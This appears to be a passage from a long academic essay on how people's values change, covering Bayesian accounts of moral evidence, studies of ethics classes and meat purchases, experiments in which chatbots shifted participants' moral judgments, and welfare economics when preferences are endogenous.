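Here *v* is desirability before the change, *v*\* is desirability after it, and the *Aᵢ* are a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Each option *X* becomes more or less desirable depending on how likely it is to bring about the things whose desirability has changed.

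Suppose a man is choosing between nursing, which he values at −2, and banking, which he values at 1. He thinks a nursing job has a 90% chance of helping people and a banking job has a 30% chance. After his mother's illness, he values work that helps people at 4 instead of 1, and work that doesn't at −4 instead of −1. The value of nursing rises by 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4, to 0.4. The value of banking changes by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.2, to −0.2. He now prefers nursing.

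The equation shows the consequences of a new value, but not where the value came from. The value would enter it in the same way whether it came from his mother's illness, a good argument or a blow to the head.

Bradley's model does not always determine how a person's other preferences should change when one of them does. Grüne-Yanoff imagines a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. To be consistent, she must change at least one other preference. She could put Chinese first and keep the others in order, move Afghan to the bottom, or reverse the whole list, and the model does not determine which. Grüne-Yanoff argues that the diner should change as little as possible. That rules out reversing the list, which would overturn all three of her comparisons, but the other two options overturn two each. To decide between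 them, she needs to know which of her old preferences she holds more firmly.

### How evidence makes a commitment stronger

Evidence about what is good can also make a person hold the same values more strongly. Suppose the woman who joined an office where nobody eats meat gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that she ought to stop eating it. Stopping is worth 10 units to her if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. By Broome's rule, she will accept up to 0.6 × 10 = 6 units of expense and inconvenience to stop.

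A colleague then shows her an argument for the claim, and several careful people try to find a flaw in it and fail. Suppose there was a 90% chance that they would fail if the claim is true, and a 15% chance if it is false. Their failure is then six times likelier if the claim is true. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

(0.6/0.4) × 6 = 1.5 × 6 = 9.

Odds of nine to one are a probability of 0.9, so the most she will give up rises from 6 to 9. Another independent argument of the same strength would raise her probability only to 0.98 and the most she will give up to 9.8, because an argument can add less when she is already more convinced.

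A Humean would say that her final want, to do what is right, has stayed the same. Even if so, giving up meat can become a lasting standard that she applies at home, at work and on holiday, and in that sense evidence can strengthen a value.

More evidence can also make a commitment harder to change without making the person more confident. Suppose two doctors are deciding whether to tell a dying patient the truth. One has thought hard about 10 earlier cases and judged that honesty was right in 6. The other has considered 100 and judged it right in 60. Each uses the share of past cases as the probability that honesty is right in the next one, so both start at 0.6. If being honest when it is right is worth 10 units, both will accept a loss of up to 6 units to be honest.

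Each doctor then meets a case in which honesty was clearly wrong. The less experienced doctor's probability falls to 6/11, or 0.545, while the more experienced doctor's falls only to 60/101, or 0.594.

| Past cases | Probability | Greatest cost | After one contrary case | Greatest cost then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.545 | 5.5 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.594 | 5.9 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.818 | 8.2 |

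A third doctor, in the last row, would sacrifice more for honesty than the other two, but a single bad case lowers her confidence more than theirs. The man who kept the Sabbath similarly lost his conviction after one conversation.

Firmness alone does not show that someone has good evidence. A doctor can be firm because she refuses to think about contrary cases. Grüne-Yanoff points out that people often forget why they adopted a preference, and that keeping it can preserve the results of reasoning they no longer remember. But a conviction based on a hundred forgotten cases may feel the same as habit to the person who holds it.

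### What could count as evidence

These calculations assume that normative evidence exists, meaning anything that bears on whether something is good or right. The usual candidates are arguments, intuitions about particular cases, testimony from people one trusts, and experiences such as seeing a slaughterhouse for the first time. In Bayesian terms, each counts as evidence for a moral claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

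Bradley and List's defence of desire as belief excludes most evidence about what is good. In their construction, facts provide no evidence about pure values. But it is a psychological fact that someone has a certain intuition, and a historical fact that careful critics failed to find a flaw in an argument. If such facts count as evidence, beliefs about facts and beliefs about values must be connected, and the construction no longer guarantees invariance, the condition that desires stay the same when people learn things. Invariance was already doubtful, so anyone who wants to allow moral evidence would do better to give it up.

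Learning where a conviction came from can weaken the evidence for it. Suppose the woman discovers that everyone who checked the argument was a vegetarian from her office, and that they would have failed to find a flaw 90% of the time whether or not there was one. Their failure is then no evidence for the claim, so her probability should return to 0.6, and the sacrifice she will accept to 6. If she thinks there is an even chance that the checkers were biased in this way, their failure is about 1.7 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and her probability should be 0.72.

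Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It removes a reason for believing something without giving a reason to believe the opposite, which is why she goes back to 0.6 and no further. The evidence on schools, parents and conformity supports many such arguments. If students trust officials because of a textbook the government wrote for that purpose, their trust is poor evidence that officials deserve it. Distrust that students learned from their parents may also be poor evidence that officials are untrustworthy. People who debunk only the views they dislike will become surer of the views they already favor.

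Disagreement raises a similar difficulty. Suppose that, before the woman hears about the biased checkers, a friend who gets moral questions right six times out of seven concludes that eating meat is fine. That should also lower her confidence that eating meat is wrong from 0.9 back to 0.6. But it is hard for her to know that her friend is this reliable. She can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but she has to check her friend's moral judgments against her own, so anyone who disagrees with her will look unreliable.

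The number of people who agree can also be misleading. If ten people reach a moral view independently, and each is twice as likely to reach it if it is true than if it is false, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by 1,024. If nine of them copied the tenth, it multiplies the odds by only 2. Conformist transmission is common enough that near-unanimous moral opinion may be much weaker evidence than it seems.

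All of these cases depend on likelihoods, and it is hard to say what would make a moral likelihood correct. Two people can both update correctly on the fact that most people find it repugnant to kill one person to save five, and still reach very different conclusions. If one of them thinks that intuitions track moral truth, she will expect such repugnance to be unlikely if the killing is right, and so treat it as strong evidence that the killing is wrong. The other may think that people evolved to feel this way whether or not it is wrong, and so treat it as no evidence at all.

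Bradley and List argue that because we don't know which moral theory is correct, we can assign probabilities to several. This is a sensible reply to the objection that basic moral truths, as many philosophers think, could not have been otherwise, which may seem to make it meaningless to ask what we would observe if they were false. A schoolchild can be unsure of a sum even though its answer could not have been otherwise. But she can look up the answer, and nobody has a list of moral answers. Bayes's rule can therefore make a person's moral beliefs consistent with each other, but it cannot show whether their starting assumptions were sensible. Experiments on moral persuasion can test whether real people respond to moral arguments in anything like this way.

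### Committing oneself without new evidence

People sometimes become more committed to something without learning anything new about it. Suppose a student has spent months comparing careers in philosophy and law, and her reasons do not settle which to choose. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the student can settle it herself. In Chang's view, some reasons are given to us, and others are reasons because we will them to be. This would explain why one rational person has most reason to work on Wall Street and another to teach or go scuba diving, even when their psychology and surroundings do not seem enough to explain the difference.

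In *What's so Hard about Hard Choices?* (2024), Chang says hard choices are difficult because the chooser has to put herself behind one option. On her account, a student who commits to philosophy makes it true that she has most reason to be a philosopher.

Suppose both careers score 6 on the reasons she was given. Her commitment adds 2 to philosophy, so she will now turn down a legal job unless it scores more than 8. She will give up more for philosophy than before, and she needs more evidence in favour of law to change her mind. By both measures her commitment has grown, yet she has no more reason than before to think that philosophy is the better career. If she had found evidence about the two careers, she could have passed it on to another student in the same position, but her act of will gives nobody else a reason to do anything.

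One can object that if she has no reason to commit herself to one career over the other, her choice is arbitrary, and it is odd for an arbitrary act to create a reason. She could also withdraw the commitment tomorrow by another act of will. A Humean can say more simply that she has formed a strong desire and stopped deliberating. Chang's account fits best where the given reasons really don't settle the choice. It is far less plausible that someone could give himself most reason to be cruel by an act of will.

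### Learning one's own values from reward

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, propose that people also gather evidence about what they value. They take common remarks like "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it" to show that we have beliefs about our own values, and that these beliefs can be wrong. They suggest that the evidence for these beliefs is the brain's internal reward signal, such as a burst of pleasure or disgust.

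In one example, a man tries escamoles, enjoys them, and concludes that he values them. Then someone tells him that they are ant larvae, and he feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. Someone else tells him that they are very healthy, and he raises it again without any new feeling, because he already believes that he values health. He then reflects that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. He would probably have felt disgusted whatever his values were, so he partly discounts the disgust.

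Statisticians call that last step explaining away. If he begins with a 20% probability that eating escamoles goes against his values, and disgust is four times as likely when it does, then feeling disgusted raises the probability to 50%. Once he takes the built-in aversion into account, disgust might be 90% likely if eating them goes against his values and 80% likely if it doesn't, so the probability falls back to 22%. The woman in the vegetarian office reasoned the same way when she learned who had checked the argument.

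This is a good description of how people discover their tastes. Like Bénabou and Tirole's volunteer, the man changes his beliefs about his values, while the values may stay the same. But if rewards also shape values, as theories of reinforcement suppose, each taste of escamoles may change the values he is trying to discover.

It is less clear that the proposal bridges the gap between facts and what ought to be, as its title suggests. A person can learn what he values from reward, but what he values may not be good. A man who felt a rush of pleasure whenever he humiliated someone would have evidence that he values cruelty. He could discount the pleasure if he thought it came from something other than his values, such as a bad upbringing. If it did come from his values, he would need some other kind of evidence to learn that they were bad.

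## Do moral arguments change values in practice?

In theory, someone who becomes more confident that eating meat is wrong should give up more to avoid it, but people may agree with an argument and carry on as before. Much of the best evidence on whether moral arguments change behaviour comes from studies of meat eating, partly because university canteens record what students buy. Another reason is that philosophers who write on the subject largely agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat, so a good discussion should move students in one direction if it moves them at all.

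### A class on the ethics of meat

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had reason to expect moral arguments to have little effect. He and Joshua Rust had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but said they ate it about as often. His colleagues Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, had both taught the subject and expected a class on it to change what students ate.

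Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested these predictions on 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, some discussion classes studied an article by James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering involved in producing it. These students debated the article for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The other classes studied an article by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life.

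In a questionnaire sent about a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The students who had studied meat were also more likely to say they should feel guilty about eating such meat (37% to 25%). The gap was smaller for those who planned to choose other food (42% to 37%).

Their purchases changed too. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a threshold that excluded most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. The drop did not appear to fade over several weeks. Most of it came from many students eating slightly less meat, and the researchers found only one who had clearly given it up.

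The researchers had originally planned to measure food choices with $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant that advertised its vegan dishes. Only a third of the students used them, and in each group just 10% of those who did bought a meal without meat. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups ran from about −6 to +6 percentage points, so the voucher results don't rule out an effect nearly as large as the one on ordinary purchases.

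Singer's article on charity was not similarly persuasive. Students who had read it were less likely to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries than students who had read about meat (*d* = −0.25). They may have resented the challenge, or the article may have made them realise how much they would have to give up, since Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. Californian students may simply have been more open to an argument against eating meat than to one against spending money at restaurants.

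### Argument, emotion or example?

The first experiment could not show why students ate less meat. They had read an argument, but many had also watched distressing footage, and every teaching assistant who led a class on meat was a vegetarian. The assistants seemed to influence students' views, because the share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical ranged from 27% under one to 59% under another.

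*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) therefore varied the film and used assistants with different diets. All 730 students in the analysis read and discussed Rachels's article, but only half of the classes began with the film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no clear difference. At the end of class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid such meat for 24 hours, and 36% did so in classes with the film, compared with 41% in classes without it.

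The film may have mattered more for what students bought. The table shows, for both experiments, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: meat ethics | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| First experiment: charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| Second experiment: article, discussion and film | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| Second experiment: article and discussion only | 50.0% | 46.8% |
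| Second experiment: students not on the courses | 52.0% | 53.0% |

In the group without the film, the fall in these larger purchases could easily be chance. Across all purchases, the share with meat fell from 30% to 25% in this group, which was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students on the courses, far fewer than they had hoped. The comparison group was also not random, because it was made up of 226 students who had not enrolled in the courses. Reading and discussion seem to be enough to change students' opinions, but the evidence that they change what students eat is weaker.

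Meat purchases fell whether or not the teaching assistant was vegetarian, from 28% to 23% among students whose assistants ate meat and from 30% to 23% among those whose assistants did not. Other people's example still had some influence on what students said and promised. When assistants revealed their diets, 31% of students pledged if the assistant was vegetarian and 20% if not. Pledge rates in individual classes ranged from 5% to 79%. One assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

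A rough calculation suggests that new opinions explain only part of the change in purchases. Among students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, 35% of larger purchases after the second course contained meat, compared with 50% among other students. Even if opinions caused this whole 15-point gap, the 17-point rise in agreement that it was unethical would have lowered meat purchases by only about 2.6 points (0.17 × 15), but they fell by 9 points.

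This calculation leaves out students who already thought eating meat was wrong and became surer of it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have kept the same belief but resolved to act on it, for example by choosing the vegetarian dish at lunch the next day. Others may have formed no new belief or plan and just found ham less appetising.

### How long the change lasts

The longest study of this kind, *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023), followed 213 students at a Californian college for three years. Half of their ten economics classes heard a 50-minute talk on how meat affects the climate and health, which ended by urging them to eat less of it. The other classes heard about economic inequality.

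Across more than 100,000 meals, the talk lowered the probability of choosing meat by an estimated 5.6 percentage points. The effect was 4.6 points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third. It grew partly because the oldest students, who had hardly responded to the talk, graduated and left the study. Among the 145 students who stayed for all three years, the effects were 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points.

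The first-year results are in some doubt. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, an earlier paper by the same team found that meat purchases in the classes that heard the talk had returned to about their old level by the end of that year. The later analysis compares the two groups meal by meal, allowing for the date, and finds no such return. Chance differences between the classes could also matter, since there were only ten, and the students who heard the talk were eating less meat than the others even before it.

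Even if the effect did last, it may not have been a change in values. The talk was mostly about facts, such as how much methane cattle produce, and did not cover the ethics of killing or confining animals. A student who had always cared about the climate could come to prefer lentils to beef after hearing it without any change in that underlying concern.

Three of the same researchers took part in a trial that appealed directly to the suffering of animals. In *Changing Hearts and Plates*, Haile, Jalil and colleagues (2021) gave 685 students a pamphlet about either factory farms or cruel dog breeders, then tracked about 200,000 meals. The factory-farm pamphlet had no clear overall effect, and the researchers could rule out a fall in meat-eating of 1.9 percentage points or more. Men ate slightly less poultry and fish at first, and women slightly less beef, but these effects disappeared after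 two months. An hour of discussion may work better than a pamphlet, though no one has compared the two directly.

People may also intend to change and then not do it. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, found that a 20-minute film greatly changed what people intended to eat but not what they ate. Small trials sometimes look more encouraging. Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, gave 39 people in Edinburgh a café voucher after they watched a video. Of those whose video was about farming and the environment, 73% chose a meatless meal, compared with 29% of the others. In their second trial, with 102 students, a video about ethics had no clear effect on its own.

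Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, combined 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants. The average effect on consumption was 0.07 standard deviations, and only 0.03 for appeals to animal welfare. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results reduced the overall average to 0.01. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praises the open data but objects to the exclusion of small studies and to guesswork in calculating the effects. The exact average is therefore uncertain, but the pamphlet trial was large enough to show on its own that a moral appeal can leave conduct almost unchanged.

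### Chatbots that argue for opposite views

Everyone in the meat studies heard arguments for the same conclusion. In two experiments published in April 2026, Lyu, Kim and colleagues instead programmed two chatbots to defend different moral theories (*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*). One defended deontology, the view that certain acts are wrong because they break moral rules, even if they would do more good than harm. The other defended utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results.

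In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more.

Each dilemma involved a harmful act. In ten of them the act would bring about a greater good, so the two moral views conflict. In the other ten it would not, so both views condemn the act. Psychologists use this contrast to estimate how much a person is guided by results and how much by rules. The method assumes that she judges by results with probability *U* and, when she does not, rejects the harmful act on principle with probability *D*. She will then reject the act in a share *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* of the dilemmas where it brings no greater good, and (1 − *U*)*D* of those where it does.

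*U* is the first share minus the second, and *D* is the second share divided by 1 − *U*. A woman who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and five of the ten useful ones has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a *D* of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

Immediately after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on *D* than those who had talked to the other chatbot (*d* = 0.90), and lower on *U* (*d* = 0.98). Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 on *D* and 0.73 on *U*.

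These figures compare two groups that had each talked with a persuasive chatbot, so they could overstate the effect of either chatbot alone. A second study with 274 Americans included a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot raised *D* by 0.77 standard deviations and the outcome-based one raised *U* by 0.67, so each chatbot had an effect of its own.

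Memory is a more serious problem for the two-week result. Participants had already judged each of the same 20 dilemmas after discussing it, so some may have repeated the answers they remembered. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting change as a sign that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments, but new dilemmas would have tested this better because participants would have had no earlier answers to remember.

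In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each one, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot tried to change their ratings of four of the wrongs without telling them, and after the other four it talked about harmless subjects, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

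The chatbot argued for a stricter judgment if someone's rating was below 5 and for a more lenient one if it was above 5. The low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Teng and colleagues contrast this with Huang's finding that conformity lasted three days, although Huang's students saw only other people's ratings and heard no arguments.

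Choosing the direction by the first rating can produce misleading results because of regression to the mean. Suppose a man would usually rate the manager's conduct 6 but gives it an 8 on a bad day. His next rating will probably be lower whatever the chatbot says, and the researchers may mistake the drop for persuasion.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the ratings of the other four wrongs into high and low in the same way. Those ratings did not change over the five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. The check is imperfect because someone who has just chatted about cats can repeat an earlier rating from memory, while someone who has discussed the manager is more likely to reconsider it.

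The check gives less support to the later ratings. After two weeks, the high ratings in the comparison had also fallen, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered barely changed. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. But if ratings also fall without persuasion, part of the two-week change was not due to the chatbot, and the claim that its influence grew stronger over time looks doubtful. The chatbot also had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

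### Why being persuaded is weak evidence

If a chatbot can persuade people of whichever view its designers choose, its success with any one person is little evidence that the view is true. Similarly, when the office vegetarians checked the argument against eating meat and found no flaw, that was little evidence that the argument was sound, because they would probably have found none even if there was one.

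If the rule-based chatbot convinces a participant, she may have learned something from its arguments, such as a consequence she had overlooked. But she has heard the case for only one side, and she would have heard different arguments if the researchers had assigned her to the other chatbot.

Lyu and colleagues' results support this point better than Teng and colleagues' do. In Teng and colleagues' Hong Kong study, strict people became more lenient and lenient people became stricter, so both could have been moving towards a correct judgment in between. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of two chatbots, and the two groups' judgments of the same dilemmas moved apart. If those dilemmas have right answers, at least one of the chatbots must have led many people away from them.

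Moral arguments may still sometimes lead people towards the truth. The better view might win more often in a fair debate between equally able opponents, but these chatbots did not answer each other. To find out, researchers would need a moral question whose answer they already knew. Schwitzgebel and colleagues came as close as they could by choosing a subject on which philosophers largely agree, but philosophers who have read the same books may not have reached their views independently.

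### Holding a view more firmly

An argument can also change how firmly people hold a view without changing the view. In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002), the psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty had students argue against a proposal for a new compulsory exam. They described the same arguments for the exam as strong to some students and weak to others. Only the students who believed they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their original opinion, and later attacks on it moved them less.

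This could be a sensible response to evidence. Suppose a student is 60% sure that she is right to oppose the exam. If she is right, she has a 90% chance of withstanding an attack, whether weak or strong. If she is wrong, she has an 80% chance of withstanding a weak attack but only a 20% chance of withstanding a strong one. Withstanding a strong attack multiplies her odds of being right by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and raises her probability to 87%. Withstanding a weak one raises it only to 63%.

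But people often resist an argument because they are clever or stubborn rather than right. A student who can find an objection to anything will resist a strong argument just as easily when she is wrong, so resisting one should not make her more confident. In a later paper, Tormala, Petty and Joshua Clarkson found that people who thought they had resisted an argument badly became less certain of their views without changing their minds. An argument that seems to have failed may therefore make the next one more likely to succeed.

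Inoculation prepares people to resist attacks on their beliefs. The psychologist William McGuire developed it in the early 1960s, by analogy with vaccines. He chose beliefs that Americans had rarely heard anyone question, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read only arguments for the belief, and others read a few objections with replies. When McGuire then attacked the belief, the second group resisted much better, even when he used objections that were new to them.

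In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the results of the later experiments and found that inoculated people resisted persuasion better than people who had no preparation, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The method can protect a false belief as well as a true one. A sect could use it to prepare its members for good objections, and they would hold their beliefs more firmly without having better evidence.

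People also hold views more firmly when they think of them as moral. The psychologist Linda Skitka uses the term moral conviction for the belief that an attitude concerns right and wrong, not just taste or convenience. In a study of opinions about torture, she, Nicholas Aramovich and Brad Lytle found that people with stronger moral convictions conformed less to a group that disagreed with them, in public and in private. This does not show that moral conviction caused the resistance, since people with strong convictions may differ from others in other ways.

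Andrew Luttrell and colleagues tested whether seeing a view as moral makes people hold it more firmly. They told some participants that their existing view rested on morality, and others that it rested on something else. The first group's views then proved harder to change, even though the researchers had given them no new reason to think their views were right.

Little of this research measures what people will sacrifice for their values; most of it measures certainty and resistance to argument. The pamphlet trial comes closer, because giving up a favourite meal is a small but real sacrifice. Haile and colleagues found that the pamphlet did reduce meat-eating for a few months among students who called themselves vegetarian, thought more about the treatment of animals, or were willing to make big changes to their lives. It may have strengthened a commitment these students already had.

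That conclusion is tentative, because the researchers identified these students from a survey they ran a month after handing out the pamphlets. Only half of the participants completed it, and the pamphlet could have influenced their answers. The researchers also tested many other subgroups without finding an effect, and say they have little confidence that another study would find the same pattern.

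### Does the change reach new situations?

| Study | What changed | Tested in a new situation? |
|---|---|---|
| Meat ethics classes | opinions and purchases | ordinary campus meals, on the same subject |
| Talk on climate and health | purchases | ordinary campus meals, on the same subject |
| Chatbots and dilemmas | moral judgments | stated views on public policies |
| Chatbots and minor wrongs | moral ratings | no |
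| Resisting an attack | certainty of an opinion | later attacks on the same opinion |
| Inoculation | resistance to argument | new objections to the same belief |

Students who bought less meat weeks after a class partly passed Bowles's test. No teacher was watching, and they could not have been trying to impress the researchers, who had not told them that anyone would examine their receipts. But a value applies across many situations, and the researchers followed only one kind of choice. Meat purchases alone cannot show whether a student had merely lost her taste for chicken or had come to care about animals for their own sake, in which case she might also object to a circus or buy shampoo that wasn't tested on animals.

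To look for a wider effect, Lyu and colleagues asked all 274 participants in their second study, after the dilemmas, about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including compulsory vaccination, legal euthanasia and the death penalty. They concluded that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to moral rules, which reduced their support for 10 of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect on any of them.

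This is the most direct evidence here that a moral change can carry over to new questions, but it depends on multiplying an estimate of how much the chatbot raised *D* by an estimate of how strongly *D* is associated with opposition to a policy. If the chatbot raised *D* by 0.2, and support for a policy was 2.5 points lower among people whose *D* was one unit higher, the estimated effect on support would be −0.5 points.

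Random assignment supports only the first of these estimates. Religious people, for example, may score higher on *D* and also oppose abortion. If so, raising someone's *D* in a conversation about dilemmas might not change her view of abortion. Comparing average support for each policy between the randomly assigned groups would avoid this problem.

The pattern of answers would also be odd if people had adopted a new moral principle. The chatbot's estimated effect was to reduce support for freer abortion, tighter gun laws, legal euthanasia and compulsory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues explain that people who care more about rules are reluctant to endorse any new policy that might break one. If so, the chatbot may have made people more cautious about change in general. They answered straight after the dilemmas, so the caution may not have lasted.

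## Which changes of value should count

Economists usually judge a policy by whether it gives people more of what they prefer. When the policy also changes what they prefer, it is unclear which preferences to judge it by. The same problem arises for a person whose own choice will change what she values.

### Two districts and two lives

Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, imagine a planner choosing between two designs for a new urban district, both powered by renewable energy. One relies on electric cars and the other on public transport, cycling and walking. Her choice will probably affect what the residents want. People who move from a city with good public transport to one built for driving tend to keep their old habits and own fewer cars.

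Suppose the residents would rate the two districts out of 10 as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Who is judging | Car district | Tram district |
|---|---|---|
| People living in the car district | 6 | 4 |
| People living in the tram district | 3 | 7 |

Each group prefers its own district, so the residents will approve of whatever the planner builds. If the two numbers in each row were swapped, each group would prefer the other district, and the residents would regret whatever she built. In either case, she can't choose by asking which district the residents will prefer, because the answer depends on what she builds.

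Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, finds the same patterns within a single life. A philosopher can take a post in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Another person would wish she were single if she married, because she would then judge marriage by high standards, but would relax those standards and wish she were married if she stayed single.

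Knowing in advance that their values will change helps only some people. A man who wants to marry only if he will go on wanting to be married will change his mind when he learns that he won't. But people's ideals usually don't depend on whether they will keep them. Someone who wants to be honest in ten years' time wants this even if he will have stopped caring about honesty by then.

Bykvist concludes that a life is good for someone if she favours it while she is leading it, and that how she would have felt about it if she were leading a different life is irrelevant. He had drawn a similar conclusion about prudent choice in *Prudence for changing selves* (2006). For the table, this suggests comparing the 6 that car-district residents give their own district with the 7 that tram-district residents give theirs.

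This view can override a preference that a person would have in either life. Suppose that a woman who stays single would rate single life at 0 (indifference) and marriage at −2. If she married, she would rate single life at 8 and marriage at 6. She would prefer being single in both cases, but she would rate the life she was leading above 0 only if she married, so on this view marriage is better for her. Bykvist therefore gives up the idea that a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better for her.

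The problem with his approach is that a government could make people's lives better simply by making them easy to please. Bykvist avoids this by considering only preferences that are already rational and autonomous, which leaves open how to recognise them.

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, doubts that satisfying preferences can be the public standard of welfare. He imagines a struggling artist who could become a successful banker. The artist now rates the banker's life at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but he would rate it at 1 if he went to business school and came to think like a banker.

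Judging the change by the banker's preferences ignores the artist's present wish to remain a person who loves art. Voorhoeve argues that such concerns are central to most lives, since someone committed to ending poverty also wants to stay committed to it. But judging by the artist's preferences would mean measuring the banker's welfare, perhaps for decades, by values he no longer holds. Voorhoeve suggests instead judging the change by a list of goods and conditions that people with many different outlooks recognise as valuable.

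### Can economics still rely on preferences?

The economist Viktor Vanberg thinks economists should respect people's voluntary, informed choices and stop trying to measure how well outcomes satisfy their preferences. On this view, changing preferences cause no special difficulty, because people can only choose by the preferences they have at the time.

An experiment by Scott Halpern and colleagues suggests that information may not be enough. They asked terminally ill patients to choose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. Comfort was chosen by 77% of patients when the form already had it ticked, 66% when neither box was ticked, and 43% when the box for prolonging life was ticked. When the researchers then explained what they had done and let everyone choose again, only two of 132 patients changed their choice. Many may have had no firm preference until they saw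 the form. If so, their choices still depended on which box the researchers had ticked, even after they knew about it.

Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, another economist, pays more attention to where preferences come from. He accepts that people constantly influence what others want, and he is willing to treat the resulting preferences as a guide to welfare as long as no single influence has a monopoly. By this standard, a taste acquired from rival advertisers counts, but loyalty to a government that controls every school and newspaper does not.

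Competition between influences prevents one kind of domination, but people do not learn from it how to weigh what they hear. A shopper facing twenty advertisers may give up and buy whatever is nearest. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that freedom also includes being able to examine and revise one's preferences. To do that, people may need education as well as a wide choice of influences.

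Mattauch and Hepburn consider whether some fundamental preferences stay fixed. Residents of both districts might want comfort, reliability and privacy, and differ only about which kind of transport provides them. The planner could then judge both plans by these shared wants. But researchers have little evidence about what people's fundamental preferences are, and even these may change over generations, for example if people become more willing to take risks.

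The planner can ask which district will make people happier without deciding whose preferences to use, but happiness may not be a steadier standard than preferences. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) points out that institutions may also shape the aspirations by which people judge their lives. A school that taught its pupils to expect little could raise their reported satisfaction for the rest of their lives.

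*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) takes a more modest approach. It treats preferences as evidence about welfare, not as what welfare consists of, and accepts that they may indicate only a range. In the table, the car district scores between 3 and 6 and the tram district between 4 and 7. These ranges overlap, so the planner would need other evidence to decide, such as the effects on residents' health. Preferences would still rule out a third plan that nobody rated above 2. This seems the best way for economists to keep using preferences, but it works only if the preferences reflect more than what people have learned to put up with.

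### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to limited options. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, yet if welfare means getting what one wants, keeping him from them does him no harm.

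Elster objected to only some adjustments of this kind. A Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want only what he can get differs from the fox, whose wants change without his noticing. People's wants also change as they learn from experience. A fox who had eaten the grapes and disliked them would have a good reason to leave them alone.

One way to tell these cases apart is to give the fox a ladder. If he then wants the grapes, he was probably indifferent only because he could not reach them, whereas a fox who has tried grapes and disliked them still will not want them. But this test would miss the most thorough adaptation. Someone who has fully internalised a narrow life may go on preferring it after the options widen, just as East Germans kept some of their attitudes long after their state ceased to exist.

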